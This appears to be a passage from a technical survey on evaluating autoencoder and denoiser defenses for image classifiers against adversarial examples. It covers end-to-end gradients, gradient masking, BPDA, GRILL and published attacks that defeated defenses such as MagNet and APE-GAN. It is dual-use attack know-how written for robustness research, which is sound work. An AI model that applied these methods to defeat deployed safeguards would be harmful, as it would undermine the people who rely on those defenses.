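- If the code computes the gradient at the rebuilt image and applies it to the original, it omits J_Aᵀ. In the worked example, it would use (1, −0.5) and choose the perturbation that raised the score.
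- Some denoisers estimate the noise n(x) and output x − n(x). The correct Jacobian is I − J_n, where I is the identity matrix. If the code detaches n(x), the software uses I alone. The gradient then looks normal, but it ignores how the denoiser responds to the attack.

### Resizing, normalization and the budget

The system under attack is C(F(A(T(x)))), where T is resizing and normalization, so its gradient has the extra factor J_Tᵀ. Programs often resize images with a separate library that records nothing for the backward pass, so the attacker has to rewrite the step in a differentiable form. In common methods such as bilinear resizing, each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, so the step is linear and its derivative is exact. Rounding the result to whole brightness levels has no useful derivative and needs a different method.

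The perturbation budget applies to the original pixels, before any of these steps. Normalization subtracts an average from each color value and divides by a standard deviation, which for red is commonly 0.229. If the code applies ε = 8/255 after this division, the largest change to a red value in the image file is 8 · 0.229, or about 1.8 brightness levels. The tester would then report robustness to changes of 8 levels after testing only changes less than a quarter that size.

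Resizing can change the budget too. Suppose a pipeline averages each 4 by 4 block of pixels into one. The smallest change in the L2 norm that moves the average by d is to move all 16 pixels by d, which has a norm of 4d. An attack with an L2 budget of 1 on the small image could therefore require a budget of 4 on the original. In the L-infinity norm, the change is d in both images.

### Checking the gradient

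Finite differences provide a test that doesn't rely on the backward pass. The attacker picks a direction v and a small number h, runs the pipeline forward at x + hv and x − hv, and checks whether

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h ≈ ∇ₓ L · v.

The test can use the score instead of the loss. In the worked example, raising the first value from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the score from 0.076 to 0.0772, a slope of 0.12. If the attacker's code returns a slope of 1, it has left out the autoencoder.

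The two forward runs should start from the original image and use the pipeline as deployed, or the test could repeat a mistake in the attack code. Any random values must be the same in both runs. For a large image, a random direction v is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along v is tiny and hard to measure. The attacker should therefore also run the test along the computed gradient's direction, where the slope should equal the gradient's length.

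If h is too large, the loss's curvature distorts the estimated slope, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. For inputs and losses of roughly unit size, reasonable starting values are about 0.005 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.000006 in 64-bit. The two sides can also differ where a ReLU switches on or off between the two runs.

Finite differences are too slow to replace the backward pass, since a full gradient for a 224 by 224 image would take 301,056 forward runs. Passing the test does not guarantee a good attack, because the gradient may be correct but too small to be useful.

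### MagNet

MagNet, a 2017 defense by Meng and Chen, uses autoencoders in two ways. Its detectors reject an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction or, on CIFAR-10, if the classifier's outputs for the two differ too much. Its reformer reconstructs the images that pass and sends the reconstructions to the classifier. The pipeline has no separate foundation model.

In the main experiments, the attack used only the classifier's gradient. Carlini and Wagner's earlier L2 attack reduced the unprotected classifiers to 0.0 percent accuracy. With MagNet in front, accuracy on the altered images was 99.5 percent for handwritten digits and 93.7 percent for CIFAR-10. These figures count images that the detectors rejected as successes for the defense.

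Another experiment in the same paper included the autoencoder in the gradient. Meng and Chen used the eight CIFAR-10 autoencoders described earlier as reformers, attacked each one together with the classifier, and tested every set of altered images on all eight. They removed the detectors because the attack they used could handle only one network. Accuracy was at most 0.1 percent when the system used the same reformer as the attack, and between 90.5 and 94.1 percent when it used any of the other seven.

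When the system picked a reformer at random, accuracy was about 81 percent, as expected if the attacker prepares for only one of eight reformers, since seven eighths of 92.5 is about 81. The experiment did not test an attacker who seeks an image that fools several reformers at once. The attack also ran at its lowest confidence setting, which accepts an image as soon as the classifier's answer changes. Such an image has little margin if the system then uses a different autoencoder.

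Carlini and Wagner added both missing elements in the attack described earlier, which used 32 autoencoders of their own. To make the classifier choose a target class t, they minimized the size of the change plus a weighted sum over these autoencoders:

Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

Here Rⱼ is the j-th autoencoder and Z gives the classifier's scores before the softmax. A term stops falling once the score for t exceeds every other score by κ, which the attackers set to 1. Each term has its own chain of Jacobians, through one autoencoder and then the classifier. Adding the gradients gives one direction that works against many autoencoders. A second sum penalized any image that the attackers' copies of the detectors would reject, so the gradient also passed through the detectors. The attack took 10,000 gradient steps.

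This attack computed gradients through the real classifier and through substitutes for the defender's autoencoders, but it still almost always worked on the real autoencoders. The experiment with eight reformers had therefore shown only that one particular attack transfers poorly.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generator, a network trained to produce images that look natural. They had access to the generator's parameters, so they included it in the loss by replacing Z(x′) with Z(G(x′)). The attack succeeded every time. The defense raised the average L2 change the attack needed only from 2.04 to 2.17 on digits and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Cleaning also moved the attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

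### A denoiser for large images

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang et al., 2017) protected a larger pretrained network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, by placing a denoiser in front of it and keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The denoiser is a U-Net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from the encoder straight to the decoder. It estimates the adversarial noise and subtracts it from the image.

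Liao and colleagues first trained denoisers to match the clean image pixel by pixel. On attacked images with ε = 4/255, the U-Net left an average pixel error of 0.014, and a plain autoencoder left 0.036. But the classifier correctly labeled only 20.0 percent of the U-Net's images, compared with 51.4 percent of the autoencoder's. Small errors grew as they passed through the classifier's layers. They therefore trained the final denoiser to match the classifier's internal features or scores instead of the pixels.

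This version won first place in a competition for defenses at the NIPS machine-learning conference. The paper reports better accuracy under "white-box" attacks, but the attackers computed the adversarial images from unprotected classifiers, either Inception v3 alone or Inception v3 together with two other networks, so the gradient never passed through the denoiser. The paper notes in a footnote that these are oblivious attacks in Carlini and Wagner's terminology.

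Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, using the released code. They didn't have to modify PGD because the denoiser is differentiable and has no randomness. Accuracy fell to 0 percent at ε = 4/255, the smaller of the two budgets in the original tests, and every targeted attack succeeded.

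### Training the autoencoder against the full attack

In 2019, two groups used the end-to-end gradient for training as well as testing. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Tian and colleagues kept a pretrained classifier fixed and repeatedly used PGD to attack it through the autoencoder. After each attack, they adjusted only the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss. On CIFAR-10, they also penalized the autoencoder for reconstructing clean images poorly.

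They then reported accuracy both with and without the autoencoder in the attacker's gradient. The last two columns below show the same defended system.

| Data and attack | No autoencoder (%) | Autoencoder present, gradient through classifier only (%) | Autoencoder present, gradient through both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, PGD | 1.6 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| Digits, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.0 | 96.6 | 82.7 |
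| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10.4 | 62.8 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.0 | 62.7 | 0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images was 63.5 percent with the autoencoder and 89.2 percent without it. An attack on the classifier alone seemed to lower the defended system's accuracy by less than 1 point, while PGD through both networks lowered it by about 20 points, to 43.6 percent. That is still well above the 9.7 percent that Li and colleagues measured for Liao's denoiser under the same kind of attack, and a little below the 48.2 percent they got by adversarially training the classifier itself. The 0.2 percent figure is harder to interpret because the paper gives no distance limit for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which can keep enlarging the change until it succeeds.

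Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder to protect three fixed classifiers. They also tested it more heavily, with 20 steps of PGD from 10 random starts on CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. The gradient passed through both the autoencoder and whichever classifier was being tested. Accuracy was 45.34, 42.94 and 45.16 percent for the three classifiers, compared with 45.89, 39.73 and 36.40 percent when they adversarially trained each classifier instead. The two studies agree, which suggests that an autoencoder can provide some real protection against PGD if its training includes the attack it will face.

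The protection depends on the classifier behind the autoencoder. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained the autoencoder only to reduce classification errors, it produced digits that a person could not recognize. A classifier it had not trained with classified 28.75 percent of the clean digits correctly. Adding a penalty for reconstruction error raised this to 98.12 percent and raised the new classifier's accuracy under PGD from 11.85 to 85.33 percent. The same penalty failed on CIFAR-10. Anyone who replaces the classifier therefore needs to repeat the end-to-end test, and perhaps the training.

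### The correction autoencoder of 2020

*Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* describes an autoencoder trained only to make the fixed classifier give the original and rebuilt images similar probabilities. The rebuilt images don't have to resemble the originals and can look like noise to a person. The training uses no attacked images.

The defense seemed to work well when attacks used gradients through the classifier only. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SLIDE, an attack based on the L1 norm, each reduced a strong classifier's accuracy to 0 percent. The basic version of the autoencoder restored accuracy to 80.5 and 81.6 percent, respectively, while an autoencoder trained to match pixels restored it to only about 17 percent. Attacks that used gradients through both the autoencoder and the classifier cut accuracy to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and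 on two simpler datasets.

Vacanti and Van Looveren argued that the defense still had value because the attack transferred poorly. When they replaced the autoencoder with a version from earlier in its training, accuracy recovered to 67.6 percent under Carlini-Wagner and 73.9 percent under SLIDE. They proposed combining several such versions by a vote. But the attack had used the gradient of only one version, as in MagNet's experiment with eight reformers. An attacker who knew about the vote could add up the gradients through all the versions.

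They also reported that their detector still caught many of the altered images. The detector compares the classifier's probabilities for the original and rebuilt images and flags a large difference. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.93 when the attack ignored the autoencoder and 0.77 when the attack included it. The second attack was designed to make the classifier mislabel the rebuilt image, and its loss had no term for the detector, so 0.77 does not measure how well the detector resists an attacker who tries to evade it.

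Detection does not necessarily protect the final answer either. In the basic system, an unflagged image goes directly to the classifier, while a flagged one goes through the autoencoder first. The end-to-end attack fools the classifier after the autoencoder rebuilds the image but rarely before, so flagging an altered image sends it down the path where the attack works. The detector helps only if the system rejects flagged images or handles them in another way, such as the proposed vote. A full white-box attack would have to target the whole decision rule, including the choice between the two paths.

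*A Generative Model Based Adversarial Security of Deep Learning* (Catak, Sivaslioglu and Sahinbas, 2020) does not specify whether the gradient used in its attacks included the autoencoder. The paper tested a neural network on handwritten digits. Without an autoencoder, accuracy was about 5 percent under FGSM and 1 percent under an iterative version of it. With one, accuracy was about 97 percent under both attacks. MagNet's results on digits were just as high when the gradient left out the autoencoder, so the 97 percent is not evidence of white-box robustness.

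## When gradients mislead the attacker

A correct gradient can still be useless to an attacker. It describes how the loss responds to a very small change in the image, but an attack can change the image by as much as its budget allows, and the loss may behave quite differently over that distance. Rounding errors can also reduce the gradient to zero, and a random defense produces a different gradient on every run.

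A defense causes gradient masking if it makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 can do this. The highest score stays the highest, so every image keeps its label, and V (the share of images with no adversarial example within the budget) does not change. But if the correct class led by 0.2, it now leads by 200. The softmax gives every other class a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The backward pass then returns zero for every pixel, and PGD never leaves its starting point. An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the scores by 1,000 or by using a loss that compares the scores directly.

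A robust model has a high V. Gradient masking raises only the accuracy measured under attack, and the gain disappears when someone finds a better attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, since an attack that follows the gradient may find some adversarial examples and miss others.

Masking can also mislead people who estimate robustness without running an attack. The CLEVER score uses gradients to estimate how large a change a network can withstand. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that CLEVER can greatly overestimate this size. One of its examples is a staircase function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere even though its value changes at each step.

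### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking caused by a defense's design, rather than masking that a network learns in training. They describe three forms.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Rounding and JPEG compression shatter gradients because their outputs change in jumps, and numerical errors can do the same. Even a differentiable step can shatter gradients if following its gradient does not raise the loss overall. Attackers often respond with BPDA, which replaces the step with a smooth approximation during the backward pass.

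A stochastic gradient varies from run to run because the defense uses random numbers. One such defense, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten runs at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They also had to stop the defense from dividing by numbers close to zero, which made the gradient explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0 percent at ε = 0.031.

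Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long computations, such as a purifier that runs a network many times in a row. The chain rule multiplies one factor per step. A thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and a thousand factors of 1.1 multiply to about 10⁴¹, which exceeds its range.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that were claimed but not proven to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0 and 9 percent. The seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55 percent of handwritten digits correctly. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claimed robustness.

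### Why autoencoders give faint gradients

An autoencoder can weaken the gradient without any rounding or randomness. Its Jacobian stretches or shrinks a small change by a different factor, called a singular value, in each of several perpendicular directions. A matrix is ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is many times its smallest. The transposed Jacobian, which carries the gradient backward, has the same singular values, so if the autoencoder shrinks changes in one direction by a factor of 1,000, the matching component of the gradient also shrinks by a factor of 1,000 on the way back.

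A narrow code makes some singular values of the encoder's Jacobian exactly zero. If an encoder turns 784 pixels into 64 numbers, its Jacobian has a rank of at most 64. At least 720 independent input directions therefore have no first-order effect on the code, and the gradient has no component along them. Training can also push some of the other 64 singular values close to zero. *GRILL* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers often limit a network's largest singular values but typically set no minimum for an autoencoder's smallest ones.

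A weak gradient can be accurate. A small change along a weak direction has little effect, and in a linear autoencoder so does a large one. But a real autoencoder's Jacobian varies from point to point, so a direction that is weak at the original image can become strong before the attacker uses up the perturbation budget.

Suppose an attacker can change an input by (d₁, d₂) with an L2 budget of 0.4. Both layers leave d₁ unchanged. The first layer multiplies d₂ by 4. The second layer multiplies the part of that result below 0.4 by 0.01 and any part above 0.4 by 2. The classifier's score is 1 minus the sum of the second layer's two outputs, and its answer is correct if the score is positive.

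Near the original input, the Jacobian of the two layers together is

J = diag(1, 0.04),

but once d₂ exceeds 0.1 it becomes

J = diag(1, 8).

An attacker who follows the gradient from the original input uses almost the whole budget on d₁. The attack ends near (0.40, 0.02) with a score of 0.60, and further steps do not lower the score. The change (0, 0.4) is within the same budget and lowers the score to −1.40. A finite-difference test at the original input would not reveal this problem, because the gradient there is correct.

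Random starting points help in this example, since about a third of the points within the budget have d₂ above 0.1. They help less with a real image, because in an image with 150,000 values, a random change of length 0.4 typically extends only about 0.001 along any one direction.

PGD's sign step would also solve the example, because it ignores the size of each gradient entry and raises d₂ as fast as d₁. This works because the faint direction is a single input value. In a real network, each direction combines many pixels, and the strong directions largely determine the sign of each pixel's gradient.

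### GRILL

GRILL is an attack on autoencoders that tries to restore these faint signals. Besides distorting the final reconstruction, it tries to distort the output of every layer along the way. Let δₖ be the distance between layer k's outputs for the attacked and original images, and let δ_out be the distance between the two reconstructions. For an autoencoder with n layers, the attack looks for the change of a given size that maximizes

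δ_out · S, where S = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁.

The gradient of this product is

S ∇δ_out + δ_out ∇S.

The gradient of δₖ passes through only the first k layers, so a faint later layer cannot weaken it. In the example above, suppose the attack starts at (0.01, 0.01). The gradient of δ_out is about (1, 0.002), so a step along it barely changes d₂. The distance after the first layer has a gradient of about (0.24, 3.88). The gradient of the product is about (0.044, 0.039), so both coordinates rise at similar rates and d₂ soon passes 0.1.

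The sum δ_out + S would also work here, with a gradient of about (1.24, 3.88), but the direction of its gradient depends on the units of the output. If the output used a scale 255 times larger, the gradient of the sum would be about (255, 4.3) and d₂ would hardly change. The same rescaling multiplies the product's whole gradient by 255 without changing its direction. Scale still matters inside S, where a layer with large outputs can dominate the others.

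The product has weaknesses too. If little gradient passes through the first layer, every term shrinks, because all the distances depend on that layer. The ∇S term is also small at first, because its weight, δ_out, is close to zero until the attack has changed the reconstruction. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient, so a small overall gradient matters less.

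In most of their tests, they looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that distorts many face photographs. They compared GRILL with attacks that maximize only the distance between codes or only the distance between reconstructions. On NVAE, an autoencoder with several layers of codes, GRILL caused 38.11 to 56.66 percent more distortion than these attacks, according to the 2026 revision of the paper. When a defense was in place and each attack was optimized against it, the gain reached 101.99 percent. On a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, GRILL gave no gain on average.

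These percentages depend heavily on which results are compared. In the 2025 version, at a budget of 0.04 on NVAE, GRILL caused an average distortion of 50.79, more than eight times the best baseline's 6.00. That version listed the gain as 52.02 percent because it compared the best result with the second best, which was another form of GRILL.

The results across models fit the explanation. NVAE had several layers with singular values close to zero, and the gradients of the baseline attack clustered around zero. DiffAE, whose layers were mostly well-conditioned, showed gains of only 10 to 12 percent in the 2025 version. But the singular values were those of the layers' weights, not of the whole network's Jacobian, and results from a few models are not enough to establish the cause.

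The NVAE comparison also lacks an important baseline, an ordinary gradient through the encoder and decoder together. Because decoding takes a lot of compute, the attacks on NVAE and DiffAE used only the encoder, so the largest gains do not show that GRILL beats this baseline. The tests on β-VAE, a simpler autoencoder, did include it. In the 2025 version, GRILL's distortion on β-VAE was 12.76 against 9.08 for the best baseline at a budget of 0.07, but only 7.86 against 7.41 at 0.05. The paper acknowledges that the advantage shrinks at very small budgets.

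GRILL measures how much the reconstruction changes, not how often a classifier errs. A distorted face may still get the right label, and Liu and colleagues proved that an almost perfect reconstruction can cause a large classification loss. To attack the full pipeline, an attacker could replace δ_out with the classification loss and include layers of the foundation model in S. The method applies only to autoencoders with continuous codes, not to those that pick entries from a codebook.

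### Are autoencoders robust without masking?

Kim and colleagues argued in 2020 that a simple autoencoder makes a classifier more robust and that gradient masking does not explain the effect. On CIFAR-10, however, the autoencoder raised accuracy under PGD only from 0.19 to 0.55 percent at a budget of 10 brightness levels. Their argument rests mainly on the larger gain on handwritten digits described earlier.

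To check for masking, Kim and colleagues tried black-box attacks, which often beat white-box ones when a defense masks its gradients. They made adversarial digits on substitute models and transferred them to the real system. When the substitutes had the same structure as the real networks, accuracy with the autoencoder was 95.60 percent under transferred PGD at 20 levels, compared with 71.24 percent under the white-box attack. The black-box attack was weaker, so this sign of masking was absent. But a transfer attack can fail just because the substitute differs from the target, and Kim and colleagues did not try attacks that search for adversarial examples by querying the real system.

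One of Kim and colleagues' comparisons suggests some gradient masking on digits, because the autoencoder helped much more when the attacker relied on its gradient. White-box FGSM at 20 levels and transferred FGSM at 80 levels each reduced the accuracy of the classifier alone to about 70 percent. The autoencoder raised accuracy to 89 percent against the white-box attack but only to 73 percent against the transferred one. The researchers accept that reduced gradients may have contributed to the result on digits. The comparison is rough because the budgets differ. The autoencoder also helped much more against the transferred attack when the substitutes had the same structure, raising accuracy from 32 to 74 percent.

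They also added the autoencoder to two defenses that they classed as gradient masking. Accuracy rose further under both white-box attacks and transferred black-box attacks, and they concluded that the autoencoder must work in a different way. The white-box result does not establish this, because two sources of masking can reinforce each other. The black-box result is better evidence, but it again depends on how well the attacks transferred.

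DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image toward the nearest point where the answer would change. The paper lists no limit on the distance. On digits, DeepFool left 0.88 percent accuracy without the autoencoder and 37.67 percent with it. The higher figure is a possible warning sign, because an attack that can change an image without limit should almost always succeed. Either the gradient misled DeepFool or the attack stopped too early.

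PGD almost always succeeded on digits at a budget of 80 levels, so the gradient was of some use. At small budgets, the autoencoder may have provided some real resistance as well as some gradient masking, but these tests cannot separate the two. A query-based attack at 20 levels or a loss that includes the intermediate layers would have been more informative.

### Warning signs

Some results should not occur if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list several that suggest masking.

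If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the gradients are probably misleading, because a white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack and so should do at least as well. SPSA and the Boundary Attack are two attacks that don't use the system's gradients. SPSA estimates the slope from the outputs for randomly altered images. The Boundary Attack needs only the top label. It starts from an image that the system already gets wrong and moves closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because averages can hide cases in which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Random guessing is also a useful check. If 100,000 random changes within the budget include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD needs improvement.

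PGD can adjust its direction at every step, so it should do at least as well as FGSM, which takes only one. If it does worse, it may have become stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, while FGSM's single large step jumped past that point. A plot of the loss against the number of steps can reveal this. The loss should mostly rise and then level off, and doubling the number of steps should not produce many new successes. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they mention cases that needed a million.

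**Very large budgets leave accuracy above zero.** With no limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy should reach zero. A limit of ε = 0.5 still lets the attacker turn every image into the same solid gray, and no classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

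Signs of gradient masking may come from a bug in the test code instead of the defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found clear signs of masking in the published evaluation of SABRE, a defense accepted at a leading security conference that year. Correcting the one-line bug that caused them reduced robust accuracy to 0 percent. SABRE's designers then revised the defense three times. Carlini defeated the first two revisions by changing one line of code for each, and the third by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

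### What passing the tests leaves open

Defense papers still use these signs as evidence. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares white-box with black-box attacks and varies the attack's strength to argue that its defense does not rely on obfuscated gradients. Such checks can expose a bad attack, but passing them does not show that the attack is good. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses whose designers had already tried to build attacks tailored to them. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) offers six automatic measurements that detect known faults while an attack runs, but an attack can also fail in ways nobody has listed.

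Gradient checks cover only a small area around each image. *DRIFT* (2025) measured the length of its defense's gradients and compared the gradients with finite differences along ten random directions for each image. The gradients were neither very small nor very large, and *DRIFT* concludes that the defense does not mask them. But the finite-difference steps were at most 0.01 long. A change that uses the full budget of 8/255 on a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 length of about 12, which is more than 1,000 times as long. As the two-layer example showed, a gradient can pass such a test and still lead the attacker away from the best change.

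The loss can mislead an attacker even if no part of the defense obfuscates the gradient. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes attacks on the margin, the difference between the highest score among the wrong classes and the score of the correct class. If one score has a much larger gradient than the other, the larger gradient determines the direction of the attack, and the attack can miss adversarial examples that depend on both scores.

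A defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed one of the standard tests and still masked its gradients. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax, which adjusts the scores and then takes the third-highest one for each class. In that test, attacks with no distance limit succeeded and produced recognizable features of the target class, such as those of a cat, which seemed to show that the gradients were useful.

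In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found sharp spikes that would trap a gradient attack. Most of the spikes disappeared when they fixed the random values. They then built a stronger attack in stages and tested it on 100 images from each dataset with ε = 8/255. To get around CrossMax, they computed adversarial images on a version of the defense that averaged the layers' predictions, then transferred those images to the real defense.

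| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD computed without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Success without a distance limit had shown only that the gradient was useful over long distances. Near the original image it was not.

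Bugs in attack code can also make a defense look too weak. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues used attack code with a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. For the corrected PGD attack, they saved the finished images and tested them with a separate program.

A stronger check is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed such a test for any system that ends in a linear classifier, as many three-stage pipelines do. Applied to C(F(A(x))), it works as follows:

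1. Choose a clean image and generate random altered copies, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Run all the copies through the unchanged autoencoder and foundation model to get their features.
3. Train a new linear classifier to put the clean image and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
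4. Run the original attack against the new system. Every copy at the limit is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.

The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack has steps. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy. For systems that reject suspicious images, Zimmermann and colleagues add a second version of the test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector may pass the ordinary version but should fail this one.

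An attack that fails the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defense might still be robust. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed only 60 percent of the time when Zhang and colleagues ran the test. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published evaluations that had overstated robustness, and eleven failed. The other two passed because an attack that finds a planted adversarial example can still miss naturally occurring ones.

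## Steps that have no useful gradient

Some pipelines contain a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly, so an ordinary backward pass gives no useful gradient. The simplest example is rounding, whose graph is a staircase with a derivative that is zero on each stair and undefined at the jumps. The chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of all the stages, so one zero factor makes the gradient zero for every pixel. Adversarial examples still exist, because a change within the budget can push a value from one stair to the next.

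JPEG compression also rounds. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mix of fixed wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of some step size. Calculating the amounts is a linear operation with an exact derivative, so only the rounding stops the gradient.

A discrete tokenizer is an autoencoder with a codebook, and each token is the index of the codebook entry nearest to a vector in the encoder's output. As Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, this lookup divides the vector space into cells, one for each entry. A vector can move within its cell without changing the token, so the derivative there is zero.

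Nearest-neighbor search compares a feature vector with stored examples. If it returns the label of the closest example, the output stays constant until another example becomes the closest. If it returns the distance to that example, the derivative exists but changes abruptly whenever the closest example changes.

### BPDA and the straight-through estimator

Athalye and colleagues proposed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such steps in 2018. Let g be the step that blocks the gradient and f the rest of the pipeline. The attacker chooses a differentiable function ĝ that behaves roughly like g. The forward pass runs the real g, and the backward pass uses the Jacobian of ĝ:

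∇ₓ L ≈ J_ĝ(x)ᵀ ∇ᵣ L(f(r), y), with r = g(x).

The forward pass runs the real pipeline, so the loss is the real system's loss. The attacker also tests the finished image on the unmodified pipeline. A poor stand-in can therefore make an attack fail, but it can't make a failed attack look successful.

The simplest stand-in is the identity, ĝ(x) = x, which passes the gradient back unchanged. This is called the straight-through estimator. Tokenizer designers already use it in training to send gradients through the codebook lookup.

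Suppose a step rounds x to the nearest whole number r and the loss is r². The input starts at 2.3, where the loss is 4, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.4. The true gradient is zero, so PGD stays at 2.3. The straight-through estimator takes the slope of r² at r = 2, which is 4, and applies it to x. The slope is positive, so the attacker raises x. With steps of 0.15, x moves to 2.45, which still rounds to 2, and then to 2.60, which rounds to 3 and raises the loss to 9.

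Now suppose the step outputs 10 − round(x) instead. At 2.3, r is 8 and the loss is 64. The slope of r² is again positive, so the attacker raises x. But at 2.60, r is 7 and the loss has fallen to 49. The identity gave the wrong direction, and the stand-in 10 − x would have given the right one.

The identity works well when the step g changes its input only a little. If g never moves its input by more than ρ, then a change of Δ in the input changes the output by Δ plus an error of at most 2ρ. Rounding to whole brightness levels moves a value by at most half a level, so an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can control the rounded value to within one level. Coarser rounding makes the error larger relative to the budget.

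An autoencoder may change its input much more. In the earlier example with two input values, passing the gradient straight through the autoencoder produced the perturbation that raised the score. An attacker should therefore use exact derivatives wherever they are informative and approximate ones only for the other steps.

Dithering reduces an image to a few color levels while preserving its average shades. One version adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 steps before rounding. A value of 2.3 becomes 2 about 70 percent of the time and 3 about 30 percent, so the average output is exactly 2.3. The identity is therefore the exact derivative of this average. Because the later stages aren't linear, the gradient of the average loss can still differ from the one computed with the identity, so an attacker would combine the identity with averaging over many runs.

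### One encoder with two decoders

In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020), how well the identity worked as a substitute gradient depended on how the decoder was trained. The defense protects a CIFAR-10 classifier and has no foundation model. Its encoder compares each 4 by 4 patch of an image with 500 learned patterns, keeps the 50 strongest responses and randomly drops 95 percent of those. It then sets a response to zero unless it is at least three times the largest change an attacker could make to it, and replaces each of the others with a fixed positive or negative value. No attack within the budget can reverse the sign of a response that passes this threshold.

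In their main design, Bakiskan and colleagues trained the decoder together with the classifier, so the decoder's output didn't have to resemble the image. In the other version, they trained the decoder to rebuild the image and trained the classifier afterward. The attacks used 20 PGD steps with ε = 8/255 and averaged each gradient over 40 random runs.

| Attack | Decoder trained with the classifier (%) | Decoder trained to rebuild the image (%) |
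|---|---|---|
| None | 80.06 | 80.03 |
| Identity for the whole autoencoder | 79.48 | 30.01 |
| Smooth stand-in for the threshold and sign step only | 61.28 | 65.83 |

The identity was almost useless against the main design. But when the autoencoder's output resembled its input, the identity worked well and beat the more detailed gradient by 36 points.

The strongest attack on the main design used this weakness indirectly. Bakiskan and colleagues made a copy of the defense that omitted the threshold and sign step and used a decoder that rebuilt the image. They attacked the copy using the identity, then submitted the altered images to the real defense. Accuracy fell to 39.53 percent, below the 42.05 percent they measured for ordinary adversarial training. They suggest that a decoder that reproduces the image gives the attacker better guidance on changing the encoder's output.

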